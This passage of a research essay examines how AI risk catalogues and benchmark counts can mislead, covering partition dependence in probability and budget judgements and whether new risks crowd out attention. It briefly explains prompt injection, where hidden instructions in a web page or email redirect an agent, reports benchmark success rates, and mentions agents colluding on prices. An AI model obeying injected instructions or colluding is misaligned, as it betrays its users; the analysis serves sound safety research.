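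Strauss and colleagues' comparison between companies and universities is more convincing, because the overall ratio of about 2.3 university papers to every company paper provides a natural baseline. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation and companies published 8, when at the overall ratio companies would have published about 23. On accuracy, companies published 24, about twice as many as expected. Companies therefore seem to favour some subjects over others, at least in what they publish. Strauss and colleagues note that companies increasingly keep findings internal, so secrecy may explain part of the difference. The difference also doesn't show that misinformation is neglected overall, since universities may be doing enough research on it.

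The number of papers also doesn't measure how much researchers in a field have learned. The companies' 9 papers on finance had about as many citations as the universities' 36, though citations are a crude measure too.

A high count can also mislead, by making it seem that a problem needs no more work. The six benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues examined contain more than 56,000 questions on bias, but 96% of these come from a single benchmark, BBQ. BBQ covers nine characteristics, such as race and gender, from a largely Western point of view, and Prandi and colleagues point out that combinations of characteristics remain poorly tested. A few hundred questions on a combination such as race and gender might add much more than another 10,000 like BBQ's.

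Prompt injection is another example. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that an agent will follow them instead of its user's. Li and colleagues found five benchmarks mainly about prompt injection and ran two of them, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, on the same twelve models. Attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent. By a coverage count, prompt injection is one of the better-tested risks for agents, but a company deciding whether to let GPT-5.4 read its customers' emails would still not know which result to believe. A study of why the results differ could be more useful than a first benchmark on some other subject.

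### AI welfare and multi-agent risks

Slattery and colleagues single out AI welfare, which 3% of frameworks cover, and multi-agent risks, which 7% cover. These two subjects are a good test of whether low coverage indicates a research gap, because there is other evidence about them.

Counts for AI welfare are consistently low, and no federal document mentions it. Many authors may doubt that AI systems can suffer, or think that welfare doesn't belong on a list of dangers to people. Research on consciousness, animal sentience and moral status may also be relevant without being labeled as AI risk. Strauss and colleagues mention companies' growing interest in the consciousness and values of their models as part of a shift away from problems in deployed products. They worry that this area gets too much attention, although a count of frameworks could suggest that it is neglected.

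To decide whether AI welfare deserves more research, a funder would need to know roughly how many people work on it under any name, whether a feasible study could change anyone's mind, and what a developer would do differently as a result. For example, a project might test whether a model's reports about its own states correspond to anything measurable inside it. If the answer could affect how a company trains or retires its models, the project has a practical use, whether 3% or 30% of frameworks mention AI welfare.

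Whether multi-agent risks look neglected depends on what is counted. Few frameworks and almost no federal documents cover them, but they have nine agent benchmarks, more than any other category that Li and colleagues examined. Most of the nine appeared in 2025 or later, so a search that ended a year or two earlier would have found almost nothing. The benchmarks are also varied. One simulates financial fraud by groups of cooperating agents on social platforms, another tests for secret price-fixing, and a third measures how often private information leaks through messages between agents. A funder who relied on the 7% figure and commissioned a general benchmark of multi-agent safety could easily have duplicated one of these.

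Even so, Li and colleagues found omissions when they examined what the nine benchmarks do. All nine run in simplified, isolated environments and give agents a limited set of tools. None tests cascading failures, in which one agent's mistake spreads through a network of others. A project on cascading failures therefore has a much better case than "more work on multi-agent risks". Researchers relying on the count alone would have looked elsewhere.

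The nine federal documents suggest a different need, for legal research. The expert panel rated several sectors as highly vulnerable to multi-agent risks, so Hung and colleagues think the subject may deserve attention sooner than current coverage implies. They also point out that the law is still underdeveloped on agents' contractual obligations and on who is accountable for the harm agents do. If two companies' pricing agents learned to keep prices high without either company asking them to, legislators would first need legal research on who is responsible, which another technical benchmark would not provide.

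### Coverage maps as a diagnostic tool

The people who make these maps can reply that they never meant them as rankings. Hung and colleagues describe theirs as "a diagnostic tool for identifying sectors and risks that warrant further investigation" and state that a large divergence does not prove a failure of regulation. On this view, a low count is like a positive screening test in that it justifies a closer look but not yet action.

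This is a good defence because few people will ever read 684 federal documents, and software can sort them quickly. Without a map, researchers and officials would probably keep working on the risks they already know rather than weigh every risk carefully. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* quotes Slattery's similar reason for building the repository, which is that decision-makers who rely on incomplete overviews may "develop collective blind spots". A map that raises ten false alarms and one real omission could still be worth making if the false alarms take little effort to check.

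The defence fails when nobody does the checking, and the researchers sometimes write as though it had already been done. Hung and colleagues explain in their method section that expert ratings and shares of documents are not commensurable, meaning that they have no common scale, but later write that some sectors lack "the regulatory attention commensurate with their rated vulnerability". Prandi and colleagues know that developers commission confidential evaluations, but they suggest that developers are "flying blind" and advise benchmark builders to use the low counts as a guide to what to test next.

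The necessary checks are often straightforward. A lawyer could check whether general financial law already covers each of the AI risks that experts consider worst for banks. Anyone planning a new test of self-replication could first look for what RepliBench misses.

It also helps to find out why a count is low. The MIT AI Risk Repository team suggests that the pattern in the policy documents may reflect how mature a topic is in policy discussion, whether technical or legal frameworks exist to address it, and how directly it corresponds to concepts regulators already use. If a topic is simply new, later documents may cover it without any intervention. If nobody knows how to measure the danger, research is the right response. If the danger is well understood but no regulator is responsible for it, assigning responsibility will probably achieve more than another study.

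## How dividing a list changes probability judgements and budgets

How a list is divided into categories affects both coverage counts and the judgements of people who read it. When readers estimate the probability of each category or divide a budget among the categories, they tend to give too little to what the list omits and too much to what it splits finely. The evidence comes from experiments about cars, weather, savings and company budgets rather than AI risks, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

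### The car that would not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) reported the classic experiment in *Fault Trees*. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". They asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed by starting failures and estimate how many each branch would account for.

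Other students saw a tree with three of the six branches missing. The instructions warned them that the remaining branches probably did not cover everything. The problems on the missing branches still occur in real cars, so these students should have added those branches' whole share to "all other problems". The table gives the average answers reported in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later account by the same researchers.

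| Branch | Full tree | Three branches missing | Correct allowance for the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.264 | 0.432 | 0.264 |
| Fuel system | 0.193 | 0.309 | 0.193 |
| Engine | 0.076 | 0.116 | 0.076 |
| Starting system | 0.195 | not shown | part of "other" |
| Ignition system | 0.144 | not shown | part of "other" |
| Mischief | 0.051 | not shown | part of "other" |
| All other problems | 0.078 | 0.140 | 0.468 |

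The share for "all other problems" should have risen sixfold but didn't even double. The students answered almost as if the missing problems did not exist. Scaling up the four remaining figures from the full tree until they add to 1 gives 0.432 for the battery and 0.128 for "other", very close to the students' answers. Another group saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches, which cover more than half of all failures. They put "other" at 0.227, when it should have been 0.611.

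Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience also underestimated what was missing. Those who saw the full tree gave "other" 0.060, and those who saw the shortened tree gave it 0.215, when the correct figure was 0.441. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to omissions as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", while students who saw the same shortened tree moved 16%. Still, the mechanics left more than half of the missing share out of "other", even though they dealt with the subject every working day. The groups of mechanics were small, with 13 and 16 people.

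In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. Leaving out causes can therefore make the whole danger look smaller, as well as change how people divide it up. Suppose a panel estimated AI risks using the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues plus a catch-all category. The panel would have to remember attacks on AI systems, competitive races and governance failures without help from the list. If its members behaved like the students, they would underestimate the risks in the catch-all category, and possibly the total risk from AI.

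Splitting a branch had the opposite effect. When the researchers divided one set of problems, such as those in the ignition system, into two branches, people thought those problems caused about 30% more failures. Adding detail inside a branch made little difference. Once a branch had a name, people could estimate fairly well how troublesome it would look with its details filled in. By analogy, someone compiling a catalogue could probably describe ten kinds of privacy leak under one heading without exaggerating the privacy risk much, but giving several of them their own categories might well exaggerate it.

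### Why people underestimate what is missing

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the low estimates of "all other problems":

- **Availability:** people don't think of causes that the tree doesn't name.
- **Ambiguity:** people are unsure where a cause belongs, so they may count a missing problem under a branch they can see.
- **Credibility:** people assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

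To separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility, the researchers varied how credible the tree's source seemed and observed which causes people could think of and how they sorted causes into branches. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to the underestimation wherever the tree's designers could not remove it. Credibility explained none of the underestimation, even though people had clear expectations of what a credible tree should contain.

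Because readers fail to think of the missing items, having them write down what the list lacks before they estimate anything probably helps more than warning them that it is incomplete. A warning might have been enough if they had simply trusted the list too much. Ambiguity is a particular concern for AI risks because many of them fit more than one category. A reader whose list has no category for multi-agent risks may count price-fixing by AI agents as fraud, which makes fraud look larger and the catch-all category smaller.

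### The drift towards equal shares

Forgetting is only part of the explanation. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) report five studies in which people's probabilities were biased towards equal shares across whatever categories they saw, an effect called *partition dependence*. They suggest that people start by giving every category the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. They argue that availability, ambiguity and people's guesses about what the experimenter wants cannot fully explain the results.

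Equal probabilities are a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing. The trouble is that they depend on how somebody has divided the list. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model the drift as a weighted average, which can be written as:

*reported probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × considered belief*

Here *n* is the number of categories, the considered belief is the probability a person would give without drift, and *w* is the weight on equal shares, from 0 to 1. People report their considered belief if *w* is 0 and give every category 1/*n*, regardless of what they know, if *w* is 1.

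Suppose a panel estimates how likely next year's worst AI incident is to fall into each of four categories, and *w* is 0.3. Its considered belief is a 10% chance for privacy, but it reports 0.3 × 1/4 + 0.7 × 0.10, or 14.5%. Then somebody splits privacy into leaks of users' data, leaks of training data, and correct guesses about private facts, so the list has six categories. The panel now reports a combined 0.3 × 3/6 + 0.7 × 0.10, or 22%, for the three new categories.

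| Category | Considered belief | Reported with four categories | Reported with six categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and other misuse | 40% | 35.5% | 33% |
| Misinformation | 30% | 28.5% | 26% |
| System failures | 20% | 21.5% | 19% |
| Privacy | 10% | 14.5% | 22% in total |

Splitting privacy into three has moved it from last place to third, ahead of system failures, although nobody has learned anything new about it. The increase is *w* × (3/6 − 1/4), or 7.5 percentage points. The considered belief cancels out, so splitting fraud into three instead would also have added 7.5 points to fraud. Because the increase does not depend on the risk's original size, minor risks gain the most proportionally.

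The formula also implies that no category can fall below *w*/*n*. With six categories and a *w* of 0.3, even a risk that the panel considers almost impossible gets 5%. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, proposes a different formula without this minimum:

*reported probability = (considered belief)^λ ÷ the sum of (considered belief)^λ over all categories*

When λ is between 0 and 1, this also moves the answers towards equal shares, but an impossible event stays at zero. If λ is 0.7 and the panel believes one of six categories has a 1 in 10,000 chance, it reports about 0.1%. Both formulas give errors in the same direction, but for a very speculative risk the sizes differ about fiftyfold, so it would be unwise to rely on either for such risks.

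Neither kind of drift explains the answers about the car. The shortened tree had four categories, so an equal share was 0.25. By the weighted-average formula, students who saw this tree would have given "all other problems" 0.140 only if their considered belief was even lower. But students who saw the full tree gave the same problems a total of 0.468, and drift in their answers is too small to explain the difference. The students who saw the shortened tree must have forgotten many of the problems. The probability given to a catch-all category can therefore be much too low even when drift towards equal shares raises it.

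### How strong the drift is

The drift is much stronger for some questions than for others. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, changed only the wording of a question. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven, one for each day. People's answers moved towards 1/2 with the first wording and towards 1/7 with the second.

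Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the five original studies with 603 Americans, after reviewers had approved their plan. The table shows the average answers. The last column gives the *w* implied by the weighted-average formula, which is the gap between the two answers divided by the gap between the two equal shares.

| Event | Wording that suggests two possibilities | Wording that suggests more | Implied *w* |
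|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 31.9% | 26.7% (one of 7 days) | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins a lacrosse scoring title | 27.7% | 25.1% (one of 7 teams) | 0.08 |
| IBM's share price rises most in its index | 19.8% | 18.0% (one of 30 companies) | 0.04 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 56.8% | 66.9% (5 of 7 days) | 0.47 |
| A job applicant receives an offer | 59.9% | 47.5% (10 of 100 applicants) | 0.31 |

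The differences were clear for both weather questions and the job applicant, borderline for lacrosse and too small to establish for IBM. The effects were generally weaker than in 2003.

In one study, people made a choice instead of estimating a probability. They could take a certain $10, or a bet that paid $50 if a named company's shares rose more than any others in the index. In 2003, 23% took the bet when the wording suggested two possibilities and 11% when it suggested thirty. In the replication the figures were 21% and 24%, so the effect disappeared. That may be partly because nobody in the replication was paid according to their choice, whereas some people in the original study received real rewards. Ding and Feldman describe their replication as "mostly successful", while a database of replications, in FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, lists it as "mixed". Both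 descriptions are reasonable, since the replication mostly reproduced the effect on judgements but not the effect on this choice.

The implied weights range from 0.04 to 0.47, so 0.3 is plausible for the privacy example, but the weight is far from constant. When Suleymanov fitted his formula to an earlier experiment on coin flips, the strength of the drift also varied, depending on how the experimenters had grouped the outcomes. For some groupings, a model with no drift fitted better. He suggests that people may be confident about a broad event but unsure about its parts. If so, splitting a familiar AI risk into unfamiliar ones would strengthen the drift as well as add categories.

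An organiser therefore cannot correct a panel's estimates with a value of *w* from another study, but can estimate *w* directly by giving half of the panel one grouping and half another. In the privacy example, the equal share for privacy rises from 25% to 50% and the panel's answer rises by 7.5 points, so *w* is 7.5 ÷ 25, or 0.3. Removing the drift from the answer of 22% then gives (0.22 − 0.3 × 0.5) ÷ 0.7, which is the original 10%. Real answers would be much noisier. Clemen and Ulu also derive a correction method from their model and report preliminary evidence that it works.

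Asking for a range rather than a single number seems less promising. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people gave a lower and an upper probability for each event, and their answers still depended on how the events were grouped.

### From probabilities to budgets

People make a similar error when they divide money. Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein give the example of two employers' savings plans in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*. One plan offers domestic stocks, international stocks and bonds. The other offers stocks, domestic bonds and international bonds. Employees who split their savings equally among the three options put two-thirds into stocks at the first employer and one-third at the second, though both plans offer the same investments.

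In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found this pattern when people divided money among beneficiaries, spread experiences over future periods or chose several items from a menu. In *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) connect it with the research on probabilities. They argue that people tend to spread any scarce resource, whether money, choices or belief, too evenly over the options they see.

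According to Williams and colleagues (2020), even when people try to allocate money by need, their allocations depend heavily on how the recipients are grouped. The effect stayed strong in a later study that showed participants both possible groupings and stressed that the grouping was arbitrary. A note in a catalogue explaining that its categories are only one way to divide the subject may therefore do little to reduce the effect.

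The evidence on choices from menus is more mixed. In one experiment from a 2005 article by Fox, Ratner and Lieb, people took sweets from several bowls and spread their choices across the bowls as well as across the kinds of sweet. In *Partition dependence in consumer choice*, Zax, Bass and colleagues repeated this in three experiments with 300 people and found no clear effect, though they do not dispute partition dependence in general. Ding and Feldman point out that Li and Feldman successfully replicated the 2005 article in 2024, mostly with very large effects.

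In *Corporate Capital Allocation*, Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011) used company records to study how firms with several divisions allocate investment. They found that these firms spread it too evenly, so that strong divisions subsidise weak ones. Economists had usually blamed conflicts of interest between headquarters and the heads of divisions. To rule this out, Bardolet and colleagues asked experienced managers to divide capital within an imaginary firm, where nobody could lobby them. The managers' allocations still changed with how the firm was organised into divisions and subdivisions. Conflicts of interest may well matter in real firms, but the experiments show that the bias can arise without them.

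A research funder with a catalogue of AI risks is in a similar position to those managers. The MIT AI Risk Repository has separate categories for "dangerous capabilities" and "AI pursuing its own goals", but puts lethal autonomous weapons in the same category as cyberattacks. If a funder divided a budget evenly among its 24 categories, the first two subjects would get about 8% between them, and weapons and cyberattacks about 4%. If the repository had combined the first two and separated weapons from cyberattacks, those shares would have been roughly reversed. Slattery and colleagues chose the categories to describe the literature well, not to show how much money each subject deserved.

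When nobody knows which projects will succeed, it is still sensible to spread money across projects that could succeed or fail independently. The categories in a catalogue often overlap, so spreading money across them may not achieve this. Uncertainty about which projects will succeed is also no reason to move money when two headings are merged. If a foundation's allocation changes a lot when its staff regroup the same risks, the cause is probably partition dependence rather than a deliberate strategy.

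### When a funder can pick only one

Tannenbaum and colleagues found that dividing a list also has a large effect when people choose only one option, as in a decision to fund a single project. A drift towards equal shares can't explain this effect, because one choice can't be spread over several categories. They offered 299 people menus of six items, with three listed separately and the other three named together on one line. Everyone saw all six names and wrote down one. Across four kinds of menu, people were 36 percentage points more likely to choose one of a given three items when those three were listed separately than when they shared a line. For instance, 85% chose an animal charity when the animal charities were listed separately, and 53% did when they shared a line.

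Later experiments by Tannenbaum and colleagues supported the explanation that people take the layout as a sign of what others usually choose. Their earlier results had counted against another possible explanation, that separate lines attract more attention. If that were the reason, the effect should reverse for unpleasant options, because attention to them should make people avoid them, but they found no reversal.

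That inference can be sensible. Authors often divide a subject finely because specialists consider the distinctions important, so a funder who knows little about the subject can learn something from the divisions. But they are a weak signal in AI risk catalogues, where they may reflect only the style of a few authors.

### Expertise and firm preferences

Fox and Clemen found less bias among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis, whose work involves eliciting probabilities, were susceptible. Suleymanov lists earlier studies that found partition dependence among professional forecasters, lawyers, doctors and options traders. The traders behaved as standard economic theory predicts when they knew the probabilities, but the grouping affected them when they had to judge the probabilities themselves. AI risk experts usually have to judge probabilities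 themselves, especially for events that have never happened.

In the experiments by Fox, Ratner and Lieb, the effect on choices was also weaker among people with relevant experience and people with strong preferences. This suggests that funders should decide on their goals and a rough division of their budget before they open a catalogue. They can then use the catalogue to find anything they left out, without basing their initial division on its headings.

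The severity scores from the expert panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed are less exposed to this bias. The experts rated each category separately on a five-level scale, so a higher score for one category did not require a lower score for another, and the formula for shares that add up to 1 does not apply directly. The bias returns if a funder then gives each highly rated category an equal grant.

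### Adding a missing risk and splitting a listed one

The length of a list is therefore a poor guide to whether it will improve anyone's judgement. Adding "multi-agent risks" to a taxonomy that lacks them corrects an omission, because it reminds readers of risks they would probably have left out of the catch-all category. Splitting multi-agent risks into collusion, cascading failures and leaks between agents may help an engineer design tests, but it adds nothing that was missing, and a funder who spreads money evenly across the list would then give the subject three shares instead of one.

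Shortening the list also causes problems, because merging categories reduces their combined share and deleting them leaves readers to remember what was removed. It is better to keep detailed entries under a few headings and divide the budget among the headings before looking at the details. This limits the effect of fine distinctions within a heading, though someone still has to choose the headings.

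It therefore makes sense to repeat the exercise with a second set of headings, preferably with different people, since anyone who has done it before may copy their earlier answers. Suppose one group of staff sorts the risks by who suffers the harm and gives multi-agent research 5% of the budget, while another sorts them by technical cause and gives it 15%. Before choosing either figure or compromising on 10%, the foundation should ask both groups which projects they would fund and what they expect those projects to achieve.

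## Whether attention to a new risk takes attention from others

When a funder with a fixed budget adds a category, the money has to come from the existing ones, and a funder who drifts towards equal shares takes it from all of them. Many people fear that attention to AI risks works the same way, and that each newly prominent danger draws effort away from more important ones.

This crowding-out argument has four premises. Suppose a ministry has ten analysts working on AI, four of them on biased hiring software, and a new catalogue includes an entry on collusion between AI agents. The first premise is that the ministry's attention is limited, which is true in the short run because recruiting analysts takes time. The second is that somebody gives the new entry some of that attention. Being listed doesn't guarantee this, since most of the 1,725 entries in a catalogue like MIT's probably go unread.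 The third is that the attention comes from other AI risks, rather than from new staff or a team promoting AI exports. The fourth is that the work that stops is worth more than the work that starts. If the minister moves two analysts from hiring software to collusion, the first three premises hold, but the fourth depends on what those two would have found out. A sensible minister would take them off their least useful project, such as a report that repeats earlier ones.

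Whether a new risk takes attention from others also depends on whose attention is at stake. A member of the public may be able to worry about hiring software and collusion at once, but a legislature has a limited number of sitting days, and a researcher who spends a year on collusion can't spend that year on hiring software. Evidence about public worry is therefore weak evidence about whether new risks displace others in policy or research.

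### The dispute over existential risk

The best-known version of the argument concerns existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that more urgent harms should come first, especially while researchers have limited resources. One interviewee in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* cautioned that superintelligence is not necessarily the greatest risk just because vivid stories about it are easy to tell.

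An opinion piece in Undark also questions AI companies' motives, on the grounds that warning of a hypothetical threat costs them much less than dealing with the harms they already cause. That is a reason to be wary of companies' warnings, but it doesn't show that anyone stopped working on present harms. AI scientists as well as chief executives signed the best-known warning, a May 2023 statement about extinction.

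People on the other side mostly reject the third premise. The forum post *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't …* summarizes their view as the claim that both concerns can coexist. Researchers have tested this empirical claim on the public.

### Experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ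 in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. As intended, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, the headlines should also have lowered ratings of present harms. The table shows the change in those ratings relative to the control group.

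| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly different from zero. The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, the only result that looks like distraction, narrowly missed the usual threshold and did not recur. The p-value for the third experiment implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small drop but not with one of 0.42. Averaging the two estimates gives a drop of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale.

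This is fairly good evidence against a large, immediate fall in concern. It is weaker evidence against crowding out, because participants rated each risk separately and could give every risk a 9, whereas time spent on one risk can't be spent on another. The first two experiments also asked people to rank outcomes, which does force a trade-off, but the article's main results cover only the separate ratings. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage, and many people in the control group had presumably seen plenty of that coverage by 2024. Hoes's summary for the University of Zurich is more careful than the article's title, because she says only that discussing long-term dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

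### Worry and attention during the pandemic

Psychologists call a general version of the third premise the *finite pool of worry* hypothesis. It holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so growing concern about one threat reduces concern about others. COVID-19 gave researchers an unusually good chance to test this, because it suddenly became a major worry while they were already measuring concern about climate change.

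Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They used four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, and three did not clearly change. The fourth, seriousness "for you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Three months into lockdown, 55% of respondents still called climate change a bigger threat to the world than COVID-19, while 33% said the opposite.

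The same researchers also examined about 124 million tweets from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the following six months, a drop of 56%. Tweets containing "covid" made up only 1.5% of the total, so if they had displaced all other subjects evenly, the climate share would barely have changed. Pandemic tweets that didn't use the word "covid" would account for some of the difference, and the lack of street protests during lockdown might also have contributed.

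Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split between attention and worry in surveys, Twitter data and news coverage from the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, found that Americans shared 80% less climate content on Facebook as the virus spread in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires.

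Some evidence does support the idea of a finite pool of worry. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) reports that climate tweets expressed less fear and anxiety during COVID-19 surges, though the association weakened after 2020. A change in who was tweeting could also explain this. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews studies with mixed results, in which climate concern fell slightly in Norway during the pandemic but rose in several other European countries. Earlier studies had found that recessions reduced climate concern.

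Attention seems to be much more limited than worry. A new entry in a risk catalogue also competes for attention far less than a pandemic does. But climate change was already familiar, and Evensen and colleagues suggest that it may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Concern about chatbots or hiring software is newer and may be easier to displace.

The evidence on policy is thinner. *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk from AI had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. This shows that politicians had given the subject some attention, but not what they would otherwise have discussed. The US federal documents that Hung and colleagues examined covered unreliable performance far more often than AI escaping human control, so existential risk does not dominate them.

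Support for particular policies may weaken more easily than concern does. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe an experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which Europeans supported climate policies less after reading messages that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression than after messages about climate alone. Another experiment, by Rinscheid and Koos, found no such drop among Germans in response to the war in Ukraine.

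### Whether priority lists change what researchers study

A list can crowd out research only if researchers or their funders respond to it. The closest evidence comes from chemistry and conservation, where people have published priority lists for years.

*The Matthew effect in environmental science publication* (Grandjean, Eriksen and colleagues, 2011) counted how many articles in 78 journals dealt with each chemical between 2000 and 2009. Copper appeared in 9,573 articles and lead in 8,926, though people have known since antiquity that lead is toxic. The study also covered 13 chemicals that the US Environmental Protection Agency considered a high priority because it had so little information about them. Together they received 352 mentions in the ten years, and five received none.

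The EPA's list seems to have made little difference. The 13 chemicals averaged 36 mentions a year from 2000 to 2006 and 39 a year from 2007 to 2009. Mentions of all chemicals roughly doubled over the decade, so the listed chemicals' share probably fell. The exception was triclocarban, an antibacterial ingredient in soap, whose mentions rose from 8 in the first seven years to 35 in the next four. The other twelve averaged about 35 a year both before and after 2007.

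The dates weaken this test. Grandjean and colleagues date the list to 2006, but the EPA document they cite is from 2009, and they write elsewhere that the agency has done such prioritisation since 2008. If the later dates are right, much of the "after" period came before the list. Even three years is a short time to win a grant, run a study and publish it.

They explain the pattern as a "Matthew effect", the sociologist Robert Merton's term for fame that attracts more fame. Laboratories already own instruments that measure metals cheaply, supervisors teach students the methods they know, and funders can easily find experts to review a proposal about lead. AI research has similar incentives, since running an existing bias benchmark is easier than building the first test for cascading failures. But the figures only partly support a runaway effect. Yearly articles on the top 20 chemicals grew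 by 70%, more slowly than mentions of all chemicals, so the famous chemicals attracted many more papers but a slightly smaller share.

A list in conservation may have been more influential, though citations of it don't show this clearly. In 2009 William Sutherland and colleagues published 100 questions whose answers they thought would do the most for biodiversity. Jucker, Wintle and colleagues, in *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, found 229 papers that had cited the list by July 2016. Of these, 70 cited it to justify research on a listed topic, 104 to support a general remark about the importance of conserving biodiversity, and 32 while compiling priority lists of their own. Even the 70 papers may not have been prompted by the list, because researchers who have already chosen a topic can cite it to make their choice look well founded.

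Jucker and colleagues also asked 222 conservation scientists and practitioners how relevant each question was, and counted the review articles published on it since 2009. Relevance and the number of review articles had a correlation of 0.29, so each explains only about 8% of the variation in the other. The researchers can't tell whether the list caused any research, because they had no count from before it and didn't compare its questions with similar ones it left out. Respondents also gave higher ratings to topics they knew well, so past research may make a topic seem relevant, in addition to relevance leading to research.

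They identified 21 gaps, meaning questions with above-median relevance and below-median effort. If relevance and effort were unrelated, about 25 of 100 questions would meet that definition.

### Following a list, the law or the money

Researchers do change direction in response to events, laws and funding. Kristiansson, Coria and colleagues (2021), in *Does the scientific knowledge reflect the chemical diversity of environmental pollution*, searched 131,227 papers from 2000 to 2019. Just 65 chemicals accounted for half of all mentions, but attention to some chemicals changed sharply. No paper mentioned the painkiller diclofenac in 2000, and by 2019 it was among the most frequently mentioned chemicals. In between, researchers had identified it as the main cause of a collapse in Pakistan's vulture populations. Attention to pharmaceuticals as a group, which had benefited from several targeted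 funding programmes, rose by 65%. The insecticide lindane, subject to an international ban from 2009, fell from 1.5% of publications to 0.05%. Kristiansson and colleagues estimate that such shifts away from regulated chemicals take at least a decade.

People who compile lists read the same news and apply to the same funders as everyone else, so research on a topic may increase without being prompted by a list, and may even increase before the topic is listed. Publications on three siloxanes, which manufacturers add to cosmetics, peaked between 2013 and 2015, but the EU did not add these chemicals to its list of substances of very high concern until 2018. At least half of the papers on each chemical had a company's employees among their leading authors. Someone who saw only the list and the papers might conclude that the listing had caused the research.

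Being on a list may also be too common to help anyone set priorities. In *How Many Chemicals in Commerce Have Been Analyzed in Environmental Media*, Muir, Getzinger and colleagues (2023) identified 19,776 substances that scientists had measured as pollutants. About 14,150 of them were on some priority list or closely related to a substance that was. The 100 most reported substances still made up 34% of the records, partly because regulators needed repeated measurements of the same substances.

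The effect of money is easier to isolate. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers estimated from US National Institutes of Health (NIH) data that it takes a substantial amount of funding to make scientists change topic even slightly. According to an American Economic Association note on the study, scientists were much more likely to answer a call for proposals that resembled their existing work. In LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers describes a comparison of applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

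If a grant shifts a scientist's work only slightly and for about five years, a list that comes with no funding probably shifts it less. This counts against the argument that new entries crowd out work on other risks, since an entry that few researchers act on can't take much research from anything else. It is an equally good reason to doubt that publishing a list of gaps will fill them. A list may have more influence on funders, who can turn an entry into a call for proposals, and on students, who have not yet worked on a topic for years.

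### How far AI ethics and AI safety overlap

Crowding out among AI researchers also depends on whether the people who study present harms and those who study catastrophic ones compete for the same resources. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers. Some subjects appeared almost entirely in one group. Ethics researchers studied facial recognition, algorithmic management at work and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions. Safety researchers studied backdoor attacks, tampering with an AI system's reward signal and collusion between agents. Several problems appeared in both, usually approached from different directions:

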